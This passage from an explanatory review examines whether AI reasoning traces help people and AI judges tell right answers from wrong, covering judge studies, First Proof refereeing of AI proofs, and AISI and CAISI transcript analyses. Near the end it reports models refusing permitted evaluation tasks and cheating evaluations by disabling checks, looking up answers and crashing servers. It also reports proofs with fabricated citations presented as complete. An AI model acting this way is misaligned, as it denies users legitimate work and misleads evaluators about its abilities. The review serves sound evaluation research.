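| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, since half the answers were wrong.)

The abstract describes traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative". People who saw a trace did accept more answers, but nearly all the increase was in right answers, where acceptance rose 15.1 points, compared with 1.9 points for wrong ones. In another table in the paper, acceptance of wrong answers was 54.2 percent without a trace and 54.0 percent with one. The abstract also says that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw a trace made exactly as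 many correct judgments as people who saw those arguments.

Palod and colleagues write that traces increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By their own figures, false trust was lower with a trace (41.9 percent) than with no explanation (47.3 percent).

The traces didn't help very much, though, since guessing at random would get 50 percent. A reader with a trace accepted right answers 1.38 times as often as wrong ones. With that likelihood ratio, a reader's acceptance would raise an answer's chance of being right from 50 percent to about 58 percent. The soil team would be unwise to rely on a reader like this.

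Even these modest differences may be partly due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. By a rough calculation, the difference between two groups on either kind of answer has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points, and more after accounting for each person judging several answers. The 15-point rise in the share of right answers accepted barely exceeds this. The 6.6-point rise in correct judgments overall is within its margin of about 10 points, and the main text gives no significance tests. The study is too small to support the paper's pessimism about traces, or much optimism about them.

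The participants also rated whether each trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and they found 56.5 percent of the traces helpful. The published percentages imply that participants accepted about 89 percent of right answers and 84 percent of wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, compared with about 53 percent and 22 percent when they found it unhelpful. So when participants felt that a trace had helped them understand the reasoning, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. This is only a correlation, and participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

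### Why arguments on both sides might help

People who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 57.3 percent of the answers, the same share as people who saw only the answers, but they were somewhat better at choosing which to accept. Palod and colleagues compare showing both sides to peer review, in which the person making the decision hears about a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

Their sample problem suggests how it might work. R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, so the model assigned to argue against the answer had no mistake to find. It wrote that someone might misapply the symmetry rule or forget a factor of one half, but didn't say that R1 had done either. A reader who can't do the integral can still notice that this argument is weak. When the answer is wrong, the model might point to a real mistake.

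The study didn't test this explanation, and the drop in accepted wrong answers, from 53.3 to 46.9 percent, could easily be due to chance. But the method takes little work, so the soil team could still ask another model to argue against each recommendation and see whether it finds any specific problems.

Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, those shown a trace judged correctly most often, at 58.9 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for those shown both sides and 46.7 percent for those shown only the answer. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, those shown only the answer did best, at 80.0 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for those shown a trace. These subgroups are small, especially the last, but it makes sense that a trace would help people who have no other basis for judging and distract people who do.

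Other studies that Palod and colleagues cite are less favourable to explanations. In a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and others, people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. A study by Sunnie Kim and others that year found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones.

### Flaws that readers miss

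In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning itself. They gave 800 crowd workers one example each, with a picture, a description of a moral situation, and a model's verdict and reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction, or added an invented detail.

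When the reasoning contained a contradiction, 69.0 percent of readers reported an error, compared with 66.3 percent when it contained an invented detail, only 39.4 percent when a step was missing, and 15.5 percent when nothing was wrong. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale. People who spotted the error gave an average rating of 1.99.

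Missing steps are a particular problem for anyone who judges expertise from reasoning traces. A trace about treating high-sodium soil might recommend gypsum without addressing whether the field drains, even though the sodium that gypsum displaces has to wash out of the soil. Every sentence in the trace could be true, and a reader would notice the omission only if they already knew that drainage mattered.

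Park and colleagues also examined ordinary reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of it. That count depends on which steps an AI judge labeled necessary, although human annotators agreed with the judge 92 percent of the time on a sample. Some of the omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to mention, which would explain why readers didn't object.

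The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in others. Readers reported errors in 50.4 percent of hedged examples and 40.5 percent of confident ones. Tone did not significantly affect how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

Confident wording could have made readers worse at finding flaws, or it could have made them less inclined to report any, whether or not the reasoning was flawed. The overall averages can't be used to tell which happened, because they appear to include sound reasoning, where reporting an error is itself a mistake.

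Moral judgments are also a harsh test, because people have strong opinions about the verdict and no answer key to check it against. Readers might be more careful with a soil report that includes a laboratory measurement, but most people have far more practice with moral arguments than with soil chemistry.

### A readable trace and a persuasive one

Raw traces are often unpleasant to read, so we can't assume that readers find them fluent. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of reasoning text for questions about events and dates, and had 25 people rate each kind. (Biswas and Kambhampati also worked on the exam study, so the two studies aren't independent.) People rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 out of 5 for raw R1 traces and 4.55 for summaries of the same traces. They rated the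 mental demand at 4.65 for the raw traces and 2.87 for the summaries.

Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on each kind of text. Three of the models gave the most correct answers after training on raw R1 traces, which were the least readable text. The researchers conclude that developers should write explanations for people separately, which seems sensible.

Users of the leading closed models mostly see summaries, which are more readable than raw traces. In the exam study, however, the raw trace raised acceptance more than its summary did. Perhaps people are impressed by seeing a lot of work, even if they don't enjoy reading it. People were also most likely to say that the argument for the answer had helped them understand how the AI reached it (83.0 percent of the time), even though the model that wrote the argument had never seen R1's reasoning.

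Better presentation can help people follow a trace. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides a trace into labelled stages and displays them as a diagram, which readers can click to see the original text. In a study, 18 participants described the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort when they used the diagrams than when they used the raw text. This isn't evidence that the diagrams help people catch errors, because participants might describe a bad strategy just as accurately.

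### AI judges and the bar for acceptance

Developers have far more traces than people can read, so they often use AI judges, language models that grade other models' work. A judge's training may cover more than a crowd worker knows, and fatigue doesn't affect its grading. But it can still mark a wrong answer as correct because of the explanation attached.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The judges saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, but no answer key. The main test had 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with each answer.

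When given no explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers on average. An ordinary justification reduced that rate by 12.7 points and a chain of thought by 13.8 points. Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques (41 in all) reduced it by 12.5 points, so the techniques added nothing to the effect of an ordinary justification.

The study also included empty explanations, which had the form of an explanation but no content specific to the question. These made judges slightly less willing to accept answers, and explanations taken from unrelated questions made them much less willing. The judges had therefore been persuaded by a coherent case for the particular answer, even though the image contradicted it, and not merely by the presence of text.

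The judges called some answers "definitely incorrect" when they saw the answers alone. They accepted 36 to 39 percent of these answers when a plausible explanation was attached, and 10 percent when the explanation was empty. The 10 percent figure gives an idea of how often a judge changes its verdict for no good reason.

It would be natural to conclude that the explanations made the judges worse at telling right answers from wrong. But the judges also accepted more of the right answers:

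| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Chain of thought | 88.3% | 71.4% |

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's ability to discriminate from its willingness to accept. It assumes that every answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, which is stronger on average for right answers, and that the judge accepts any answer whose impression passes a certain bar. If *H* is the share of right answers accepted and *F* the share of wrong answers accepted, then:

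discrimination: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bar for acceptance: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a *d′* of 0, however many it accepts. A lower *c* means the judge accepts answers more readily.

For the averages in the table, *d′* rises from about 0.5 to 0.6, while *c* falls from about −0.5 to −0.9. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures separately for each judge and found the same pattern. With a chain of thought, *c* fell by 0.45 on average, and *d′* showed no clear change. The judges could discriminate about as well as before, but they accepted answers more readily.

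If a judge has only lowered its standard for accepting answers, telling it to be stricter might fix the problem, but if it has lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, the instruction will just make it reject more of everything. Cai and colleagues told ten of the judges to be conservative, which increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25 percent compared with the explanations alone. Having the judges answer the question themselves first increased it by 13 percent. The results varied a great deal, and the conservative instruction made no real difference for one judge.

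Knowing the answer didn't fully protect the judges from persuasive explanations either. They answered 93.2 percent of a set of easy questions correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84 to 77 percent.

The effect was strongest in the open-weight judges, whose rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points. Two of the six closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna was misled on a separate set of questions. Neither is among the strongest models of December 2026, which could reasonably be expected to do better, but that would need to be tested.

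Applying the same formulas to the exam study gives a *d′* of about 0.2 and a *c* of −0.2 for people who saw only the answer. With a trace, *d′* is about 0.6 and *c* is −0.4. With arguments for and against, *d′* is about 0.5 and *c* is −0.2. If the small sample can be trusted, the trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones but also made them more willing to accept answers overall, while the arguments for and against helped about as much without making them more willing to accept answers.

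### Judges that become stricter

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found that seeing a model's reasoning shifted judges' assessments in both directions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 text-only factual questions and got only 23.2 percent right. Various judges then assessed each answer with and without the model's reasoning. The percentages below are recalculated from the published results, which give errors as a share of all answers.

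| Judge | Right answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning | *d′*, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84%, 96% | 50%, 86% | 1.0, 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89%, 83% | 30%, 29% | 1.7, 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91%, 75% | 45%, 23% | 1.5, 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91%, 56% | 29%, 8% | 1.9, 1.6 |

The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted nearly every answer once it could read the reasoning. It also got worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so greater leniency was only part of its problem.

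Tu and colleagues say the stronger judges sometimes used the reasoning effectively. Claude's verdicts matched the truth 75.8 percent of the time without the reasoning and 84.0 percent with it. But Claude also rejected more than four in ten right answers with the reasoning, up from about one in ten without it. Being stricter raised its accuracy because three-quarters of the answers were wrong. None of the four judges in the table was better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the reasoning than without it, at least by this measure.

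The opposite happened on a set of school mathematics problems, where 94 percent of the answers were right. When Qwen3-8B read the reasoning, it accepted 99 percent of the answers, and its accuracy rose from 75.2 to 94.6 percent. This rise does not show that traces made it a better judge, because the same readiness to accept answers had ruined its verdicts on the factual questions. A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were right.

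Even the strong judges accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which produces much better-written traces than the small Qwen model. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looked convincing even when the answer was wrong. This should worry the soil team, because a fine-tuned model explains its wrong answers in polished prose.

To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. These statements break the flow but don't affect whether the answer is right. When they came at the start, the share of answers accepted fell from 91.0 to 61.0 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 48.6 to 18.4 percent for GPT-4o, and from 24.4 to 1.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, although 44.8 percent of the answers in this set were right. Acceptance usually fell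 less when the statements came at the end.

Some suspicion is fair, since a person might also distrust someone who began an answer about pop music with a remark about the Earth's orbit. But a judge that rejects nearly every correct answer because of a few stray sentences isn't assessing the answers. When the researchers made the inserted statements false, acceptance usually fell further, though adding more false statements didn't consistently lower it. Both fluency and truth affected the verdicts, and in this experiment the loss of fluency alone changed a large share of them.

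These judges are all old models now, and they had to give a verdict immediately, without reasoning first. Judges that work through the problem first might do better. The wording of the task can matter too. Park and colleagues had AI judges look for missing steps in the moral arguments. When asked a general question about errors, the judges found 31 percent of the missing steps. When the prompt listed the kinds of error to look for, they found 79 percent. They wrongly flagged 20 percent of sound arguments in both cases, so the list made them better at telling flawed arguments from sound ones. A prompt aimed specifically at missing steps found 90 percent, but false alarms rose to 50 percent, so it mostly made the judges more likely to flag any argument.

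### Experts with time to check

None of these studies tested specialists who had enough time to check traces in their own subject. Dr. Fox's listeners were specialists in other subjects, the exam study deliberately used people who couldn't verify the answers, and the crowd workers in the moral study each saw one short example. The results apply fairly directly to a manager who reads reasoning traces about soil without knowing any soil science, but much less directly to an agronomist who has an afternoon to compare the traces with a laboratory report.

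An agronomist can divide 4 by 20 and look up the threshold, and fluent writing won't change the result. But fluency could still influence which claims the agronomist checks. While designing their tool, Felder and colleagues watched four experts in machine learning and visualisation read traces. All four started with the summaries and opened only the parts that interested them. An agronomist who read this way would probably catch a strange recommendation about gypsum, but might miss a wrong figure that was confidently stated and about the right size, or the absence of a question about drainage.

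Mathematicians who referee AI proofs come closer to meeting the conditions that these studies lack. To test how traces affect expert judgments about soil, researchers would have to give agronomists right and wrong answers, some with traces and some without, and record how many of each kind they accepted. Measuring agreement among the agronomists would not be enough, because a fluent trace could lead them all to the same wrong verdict.

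## Expert refereeing of AI proofs on unpublished problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that the model had found existing solutions in papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, didn't know about. Weil deleted the post. Even the person who maintains such a database can't be sure that a problem is still open, so a correct proof of a problem listed as open is weak evidence that a model worked the proof out itself.

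First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. Mathematicians in the relevant fields judge the models' finished proofs without reading the reasoning traces behind them, so the project tests whether a polished argument is valid but not whether the trace is faithful.

### Keeping the questions new

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose ten questions that had come up in their own research for the February 2026 batch. Each had a proof of about five pages or less that they had kept off the internet. They published the questions and encrypted answers, then released the decrypted answers about a week later.

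The team had first tried about 20 candidates on public models, and kept only questions for which the models didn't find an existing answer. Even so, a rough sketch of the proof for one question had been on its author's website, and GPT-5.2 Pro cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof. Testing a question on a company's model also gives the company a copy. By the team's reading of the terms, Google kept such data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

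For the June batch, contributors could test their problems only through a service that retained no data. Versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had up to 30 minutes for each attempt, and none solved any of the ten problems in the final set. This makes the set harder than a random sample of research lemmas, so the June scores probably understate how useful the models were to a working mathematician.

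An unpublished problem can still be close to a published one. Richard Schwartz proved a theorem about paper Möbius bands in a 2025 paper, then wrote a variant for June that a model couldn't solve just by citing the theorem. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof, in places even keeping the labels B, T, D and H. None properly credited the paper. Adapting a proof to a new setting takes some understanding of how it works, but much less than finding the original proof.

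### February's informal judging

The February round had no formal referees. People posted their models' proofs and mathematicians discussed them online. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that, almost as soon as the official answers came out, experts were questioning proofs that had at first looked credible.

One of these came from OpenAI, which had run an internal model on all ten questions. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company writes that it initially thought its proof for question 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the First Proof team's commentary and other people's analysis.

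That commentary, by Paul Nelson, discusses an attempt at Question 2 by another model, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The question is, roughly, whether a single function can do a certain job for every member of a large family. The model chose a suitable function and correctly reduced the problem to showing that a simpler integral isn't zero. It then claimed that it could make the quantity inside the integral constant, which would obviously make the integral nonzero. This step contained all the difficulty of the question, but the model justified it with a "standard Howe-vector existence result" whose condition never holds.

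Nelson knew the strategy couldn't succeed, so he worked backwards to find the first claim that was stronger than the truth. Mohammed Abouzaid did something similar with question 8, about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. The models smoothed the surface near each corner and edge and then glued the pieces together. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap, because the models never checked that the pieces were compatible. A careful reading of one proof showed that the model had assumed it could choose neighbourhoods of the edges and corners that don't overlap, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner.

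Nikhil Srivastava rejected an attempt at question 4 partly because it never used a condition without which the inequality is false. If the argument were valid, it would also prove the inequality in cases where it fails. A reader can apply this test without checking every line, but must know which conditions are necessary.

The February count took weeks to settle. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later reported that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared correct, though experts still disagreed about one of DeepMind's. Daniel Litt, a mathematician outside the project, thought the models had together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, but said they had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.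 OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had suggested retrying promising strategies and, for some problems, had picked the best of a few attempts. The February results therefore don't show what its model could do alone.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

In June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves for *First Proof Second Batch*. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and combine or check its work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. A technical fault stopped one harness, ProofCouncil, from answering one problem, which left 39 proofs.

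The organisers gave the proofs random animal names and assigned each to two or three of 30 referees with expertise in the field. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject, and the organisers counted the top two ratings as passes. An error was minor if the referees would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. Poor writing or citations could not lower the rating of a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions.

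The editors made the final decisions, which come to the following totals:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen of the 39 proofs passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. Momus's developers reported faults that had corrupted its run. Without Momus, 16 of 29 proofs passed, so a finished proof from one of the other systems was right only slightly more than half the time. In at least five of the 22 failures, the system's output included a statement that the solution was incomplete, which could have warned a reader. Other failed proofs were presented as complete.

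ProofCouncil's best proof showed that a certain randomly disturbed heat equation can't have more than one long-run equilibrium. It took a different route from the human authors' proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

The referees knew that every proof came from an AI system, and the organisers didn't include any human proofs, so the results can't show whether an equally polished human proof would have been more reliable. People also publish polished proofs that contain mistakes. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected.

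### The hardest step

The referees repeatedly found that the systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest ones. For example, all the referees rejected ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof on matroids (abstract structures that generalise linear independence), although they found the writing generally lucid and readable. The model covered easy material at length but wrote only one vague paragraph on the crucial step, where it appealed to "standard arguments" that weren't sufficient and cited several important works that had nothing to do with the claim.

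If a proof has 40 steps and one is false, a reader who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of checking the false one. A reader who checks the five easiest to follow will probably do worse, because the model explains the routine steps best and tends to get them right. The careful detail in those steps also makes the whole proof look trustworthy. The citations in the matroid proof would reassure anyone who recognised the titles and didn't open the papers.

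An AI proof can fail because of one missing word. On the heat equation problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof and identified the key point correctly. It then cited a known result as if it held everywhere, when the result holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning that it can fail on a set of points that the equilibrium in question gives zero probability. The problem was to determine whether a second equilibrium exists, and one could lie entirely on those points. The editors remarked that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

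On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, the same model quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. A referee could easily discover this by looking up the proposition, but would find it very hard to detect from the proof alone, because the deduction is valid.

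*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) uses the February commentaries to sort such errors into four types. Each type takes a different kind of check to find.

| Failure | Example from February | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Lemmas credited to a well-known topology paper that doesn't contain them | Opening the cited source |
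| Smuggled premise: an unproved claim presented as background knowledge | A false claim that two probability measures are equivalent | Knowing that the claim needs a proof |
| Silent reformulation: solving an easier problem | A random process defined with the very formulas that the question had ruled out | Comparing the final result with the question |
| Local-to-global gap: correct pieces that may not fit together | The smoothed corners and edges | Checking the places where the pieces meet |

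The error categories overlap. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee treat the "standard Howe-vector existence result" as related to fabricated citations, but it fits their definition of a smuggled premise at least as well.

They also generated eight proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in the February tests, and none was correct. They found a smuggled premise in all eight but confirmed no fabricated citations. In one proof, the model called the equivalence of the two measures "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and the rest of its argument followed correctly from that false claim.

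The researchers' tool searched for suspicious phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then had an AI judge decide whether the sentence hid an unproved claim. It found such claims in only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model had typically applied a real theorem or formula in a setting where it doesn't hold, with no suspicious wording. The study is very small, and the researchers chose questions already known for these errors. Since all eight proofs were flawed, the study also can't show how often the tool would wrongly flag a correct proof.

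### Correct proofs that read badly

UCLA Moonshot correctly solved a June problem in topology, but the referees agreed that its proof fell below publication standards. It was far too long, and the model used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. A reader judging by the writing alone would have chosen the lucid but incorrect proof about matroids over this one.

The referees also found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof about lattices correct and complete, but one said it had its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out". ProofCouncil's correct solution to a problem in computability theory included a general description of its strategy that one referee called "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The technical steps didn't rely on this description, but a reader skimming the proof for its main idea would have.

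The disagreements that the editors describe were about writing and repairs, not whether a proof should pass. One referee rated the computability proof essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions to its wording. On ProofCouncil's matroid proof, the referees debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject it. The model had wrongly attributed a crucial fact to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time on ideas for proving it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. The referees could ask one another mathematical questions, though only for clarification, so their reports weren't completely independent.

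The single rating used in June partly mixed correctness with other qualities, since a proof could need minor revisions for an error or only for missing citations. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that, for October, about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

The October scoring also penalised wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, and a system that declined to answer got 0. If a right proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and *p* is the probability that a proof is right, the expected score for submitting it is

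*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is above zero only if *p* is more than one half, so a system should withhold doubtful proofs to get a high score.

| System | Main model | Proofs counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 5, with 5 declined |
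| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 |

Siege, which Anthropic provided, was right on three of the five problems it attempted. GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, was right on seven of ten. Because Siege submitted proofs selectively, the referees had fewer doubtful ones to read, but in this small sample its proofs were no more reliable than Astra's.

First Proof (2026) reports that every Humanize submission contained major errors, although each of the ten problems was solved correctly by at least one system. A reader's trust in a proof should therefore depend heavily on which system wrote it. Like Humanize, the soil team's model is open-weight, but we can infer very little about its reasoning on soil from Humanize's score on research mathematics.

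The proofs were correct much more often than they were well written. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition, but only one of its ten answers wasn't correct, so a reader who rejected the badly written answers would have rejected some correct ones. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

A November study suggests one reason why correct AI proofs can be tedious. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. They measured how similar each proof's citations of earlier results were to those in Heath's English edition, dividing the number of results that both proofs cited by the number that at least one cited. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, the similarity is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

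The average was about 0.68 between separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.37 between Opus and Heath. About 40 percent of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13 percent of Heath's. The models tended to rebuild an argument from basic parts where Heath's text cites a later theorem. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

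Part of the gap may come from record-keeping. The researchers told the models to list everything they used, while Heath's text leaves many definitions uncited. But the models still cited results from further back when only theorems were counted. More seriously, Heath is the only human in the comparison, and another geometer might also differ a good deal from him. The study also didn't measure how easy the proofs were to read, so its link between this style and poor readability is a guess.

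### What a machine check changes

In Lean, a model can't justify a step by citing "standard arguments", because the computer accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. How well the model writes therefore doesn't affect the verdict. Barkallah and colleagues say such proofs are easy to check because every step has one exact meaning and the proof divides into units with stated premises and conclusions.

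The test does not need referees either. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems open as of August 2026 and required answers in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent with a budget of $300 per problem. Answers to unsolved problems also cannot have leaked, unless a forgotten paper contains one.

A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, as SiliconANGLE pointed out when it reported ten new results from Astra. Lean will accept a correct proof of an easier theorem, so a proof can pass the check even if the question was changed without acknowledgment.

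Most research proofs are never checked in Lean. Barkallah and colleagues note that its libraries don't yet cover much of modern mathematics, and that formalising a piece of research can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. They propose a compromise in which one model rewrites a proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its premises and conclusion, then checks each module separately.

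One of their examples is an olympiad proof. An early step shows that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step uses this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. But the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. The two statements sound alike in a long proof, but a reader who writes the premise beside the step that uses it can see the difference.

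The method found errors more accurately than asking a model to grade the whole proof, including on a set of 16 proofs with 24 errors taken from the June referee reports. It offers no guarantee, though, because a language model does both the rewriting and the checking.

Outside mathematics, the main obstacle is usually checking the premises. A program can confirm that 4 divided by 20 is 20 percent and that 20 is more than 15, but not that the technician read the instrument correctly, that the 15 percent rule suits this clay, or that the field drains well enough for gypsum to work. A formal proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, and for soil those premises are facts about a field. To check the drainage, somebody has to dig a hole, fill it with water and time how long it takes to empty.

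## What systematic reading of transcripts finds

The First Proof referees saw only finished proofs. An evaluator with a transcript can also see what the model searched for, which error messages it got, and what it tried before it settled on an answer. Suppose the soil team gives its model search and file tools, sets it a test, and marks each answer right or wrong. Some of the marks could be misleading, and the transcripts might show why:

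| What the transcript shows | Mark | Why the mark misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The model opened a file that contained the answers | Right | It copied the answer |
| The laboratory report attached to the question has no sodium figure | Wrong | Nobody could have answered |
| The model declined to discuss ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also go into explosives | Wrong | It never tried the question |
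| The model wrote that it couldn't tell, then picked option B | Right | It made a lucky guess |
| The model read a depth in inches as centimetres | Wrong | It may know the soil science and have misread the question |

Reading can therefore push an estimate of a model's knowledge up or down, and evaluators have found real cases of both.

### Refusals in 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, usually reports the share of tasks a model can solve. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that this figure shows how often a model fails but not why. To find out why, AISI studied nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles that required finding a hidden string of text called a flag. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer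 than 10,000 words.

The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the puzzles. They then counted messages and tool calls across the whole collection. Finally, they used keyword searches and an AI classifier to look for behaviour they had noticed while reading.

The message counts revealed the most serious problem, which was that one model repeatedly refused to do the task. About 30 percent of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95 percent of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually typed this into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve puzzles it had never tried.

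Other models tried and then gave up. One wrote a farewell that began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration" and declared the task impossible. On ten unsolved puzzles, three older models said that the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20 to 60 percent of their messages. The newest models almost never did this, and the newest model from each of the two developers solved 55 percent of the puzzles at least once. But 31 percent of the transcripts from one of these two models contained a usage policy warning, so even its score may be too low.

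AISI also found that two models barely used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high", so an evaluator would have had little reasoning to assess.

AISI acknowledges that its reviewers had no strict protocol for what to record, that the classifier read one message at a time, and that nobody had checked its labels against human ones. But the main finding about refusals doesn't depend on the classifier, because it also appears in the message counts and keyword searches.

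### Right answers by the wrong route

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts for undeserved passes. Hamin and Edelman, who led the write-up in late 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. A model can cheat in this sense without breaking any stated rule. The table gives the share of transcripts in which cheating led to a pass.

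| Test | What some models did | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | Looked up newer code in which someone had already fixed the bug | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

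In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader recorded a success. CAISI also describes a case in which a bug made a software check fail, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned off the check and submitted that as its solution.

People at CAISI confirmed every successful case, but the search may have missed others, so the percentages are minimums. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. For example, every model in one comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one puzzle, and none of the guesses was right.

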